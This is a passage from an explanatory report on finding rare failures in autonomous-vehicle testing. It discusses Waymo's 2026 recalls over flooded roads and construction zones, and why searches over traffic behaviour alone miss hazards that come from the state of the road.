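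Developers could use crashes involving autonomous vehicles instead, but there are few of them. Waymo (2026) reported in February that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. At the human benchmark of two crashes per million miles, a fleet would have about 400 crashes over that distance, and a safer fleet would have fewer. Even a very large fleet would therefore provide only hundreds of examples, while traffic models usually learn from hundreds of thousands.

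### Waymo's recalls over floods and construction zones

Recalls provide an outside check on where rare failures occur. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May because they might not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

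As a temporary fix, Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive. Later in May, Claims Journal (2026) reported that another empty Waymo car had become stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta and that the company had paused service there.

The second recall, in June, covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo found that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. By 29 June, it had installed new software on all its driverless vehicles.

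In November, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after further encounters with construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets (Weaver, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*, 2026). Two new recalls followed, covering all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, after vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

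In the floods and construction zones, the rare element was the state of the road. The searches over traffic behaviour described earlier draw other road users' trajectories, Y, from P(Y|X), where X includes the map. If X shows a dry, open road, it stays dry and open however unusual Y is. Time to collision would also miss the danger of a car heading into water, because there is no other vehicle to hit. Training on crash videos does not solve this problem if the model learns only how vehicles moved.

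The construction zones are a partial exception. Nearby traffic may have contributed to some of the failures there if the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A search over other drivers' behaviour might have found those failures, but only in a scene that already contained the cones.

The recall reports do not describe how Waymo tests its software, so they do not show that any particular search method failed. Waymo could already simulate unusual road conditions, and in February, two months before the flood incident, it published a simulation of a street under standing water. A test will include a flooded road at 40 miles per hour only if someone chooses to simulate one or if a search varies the road and weather as well as the traffic.
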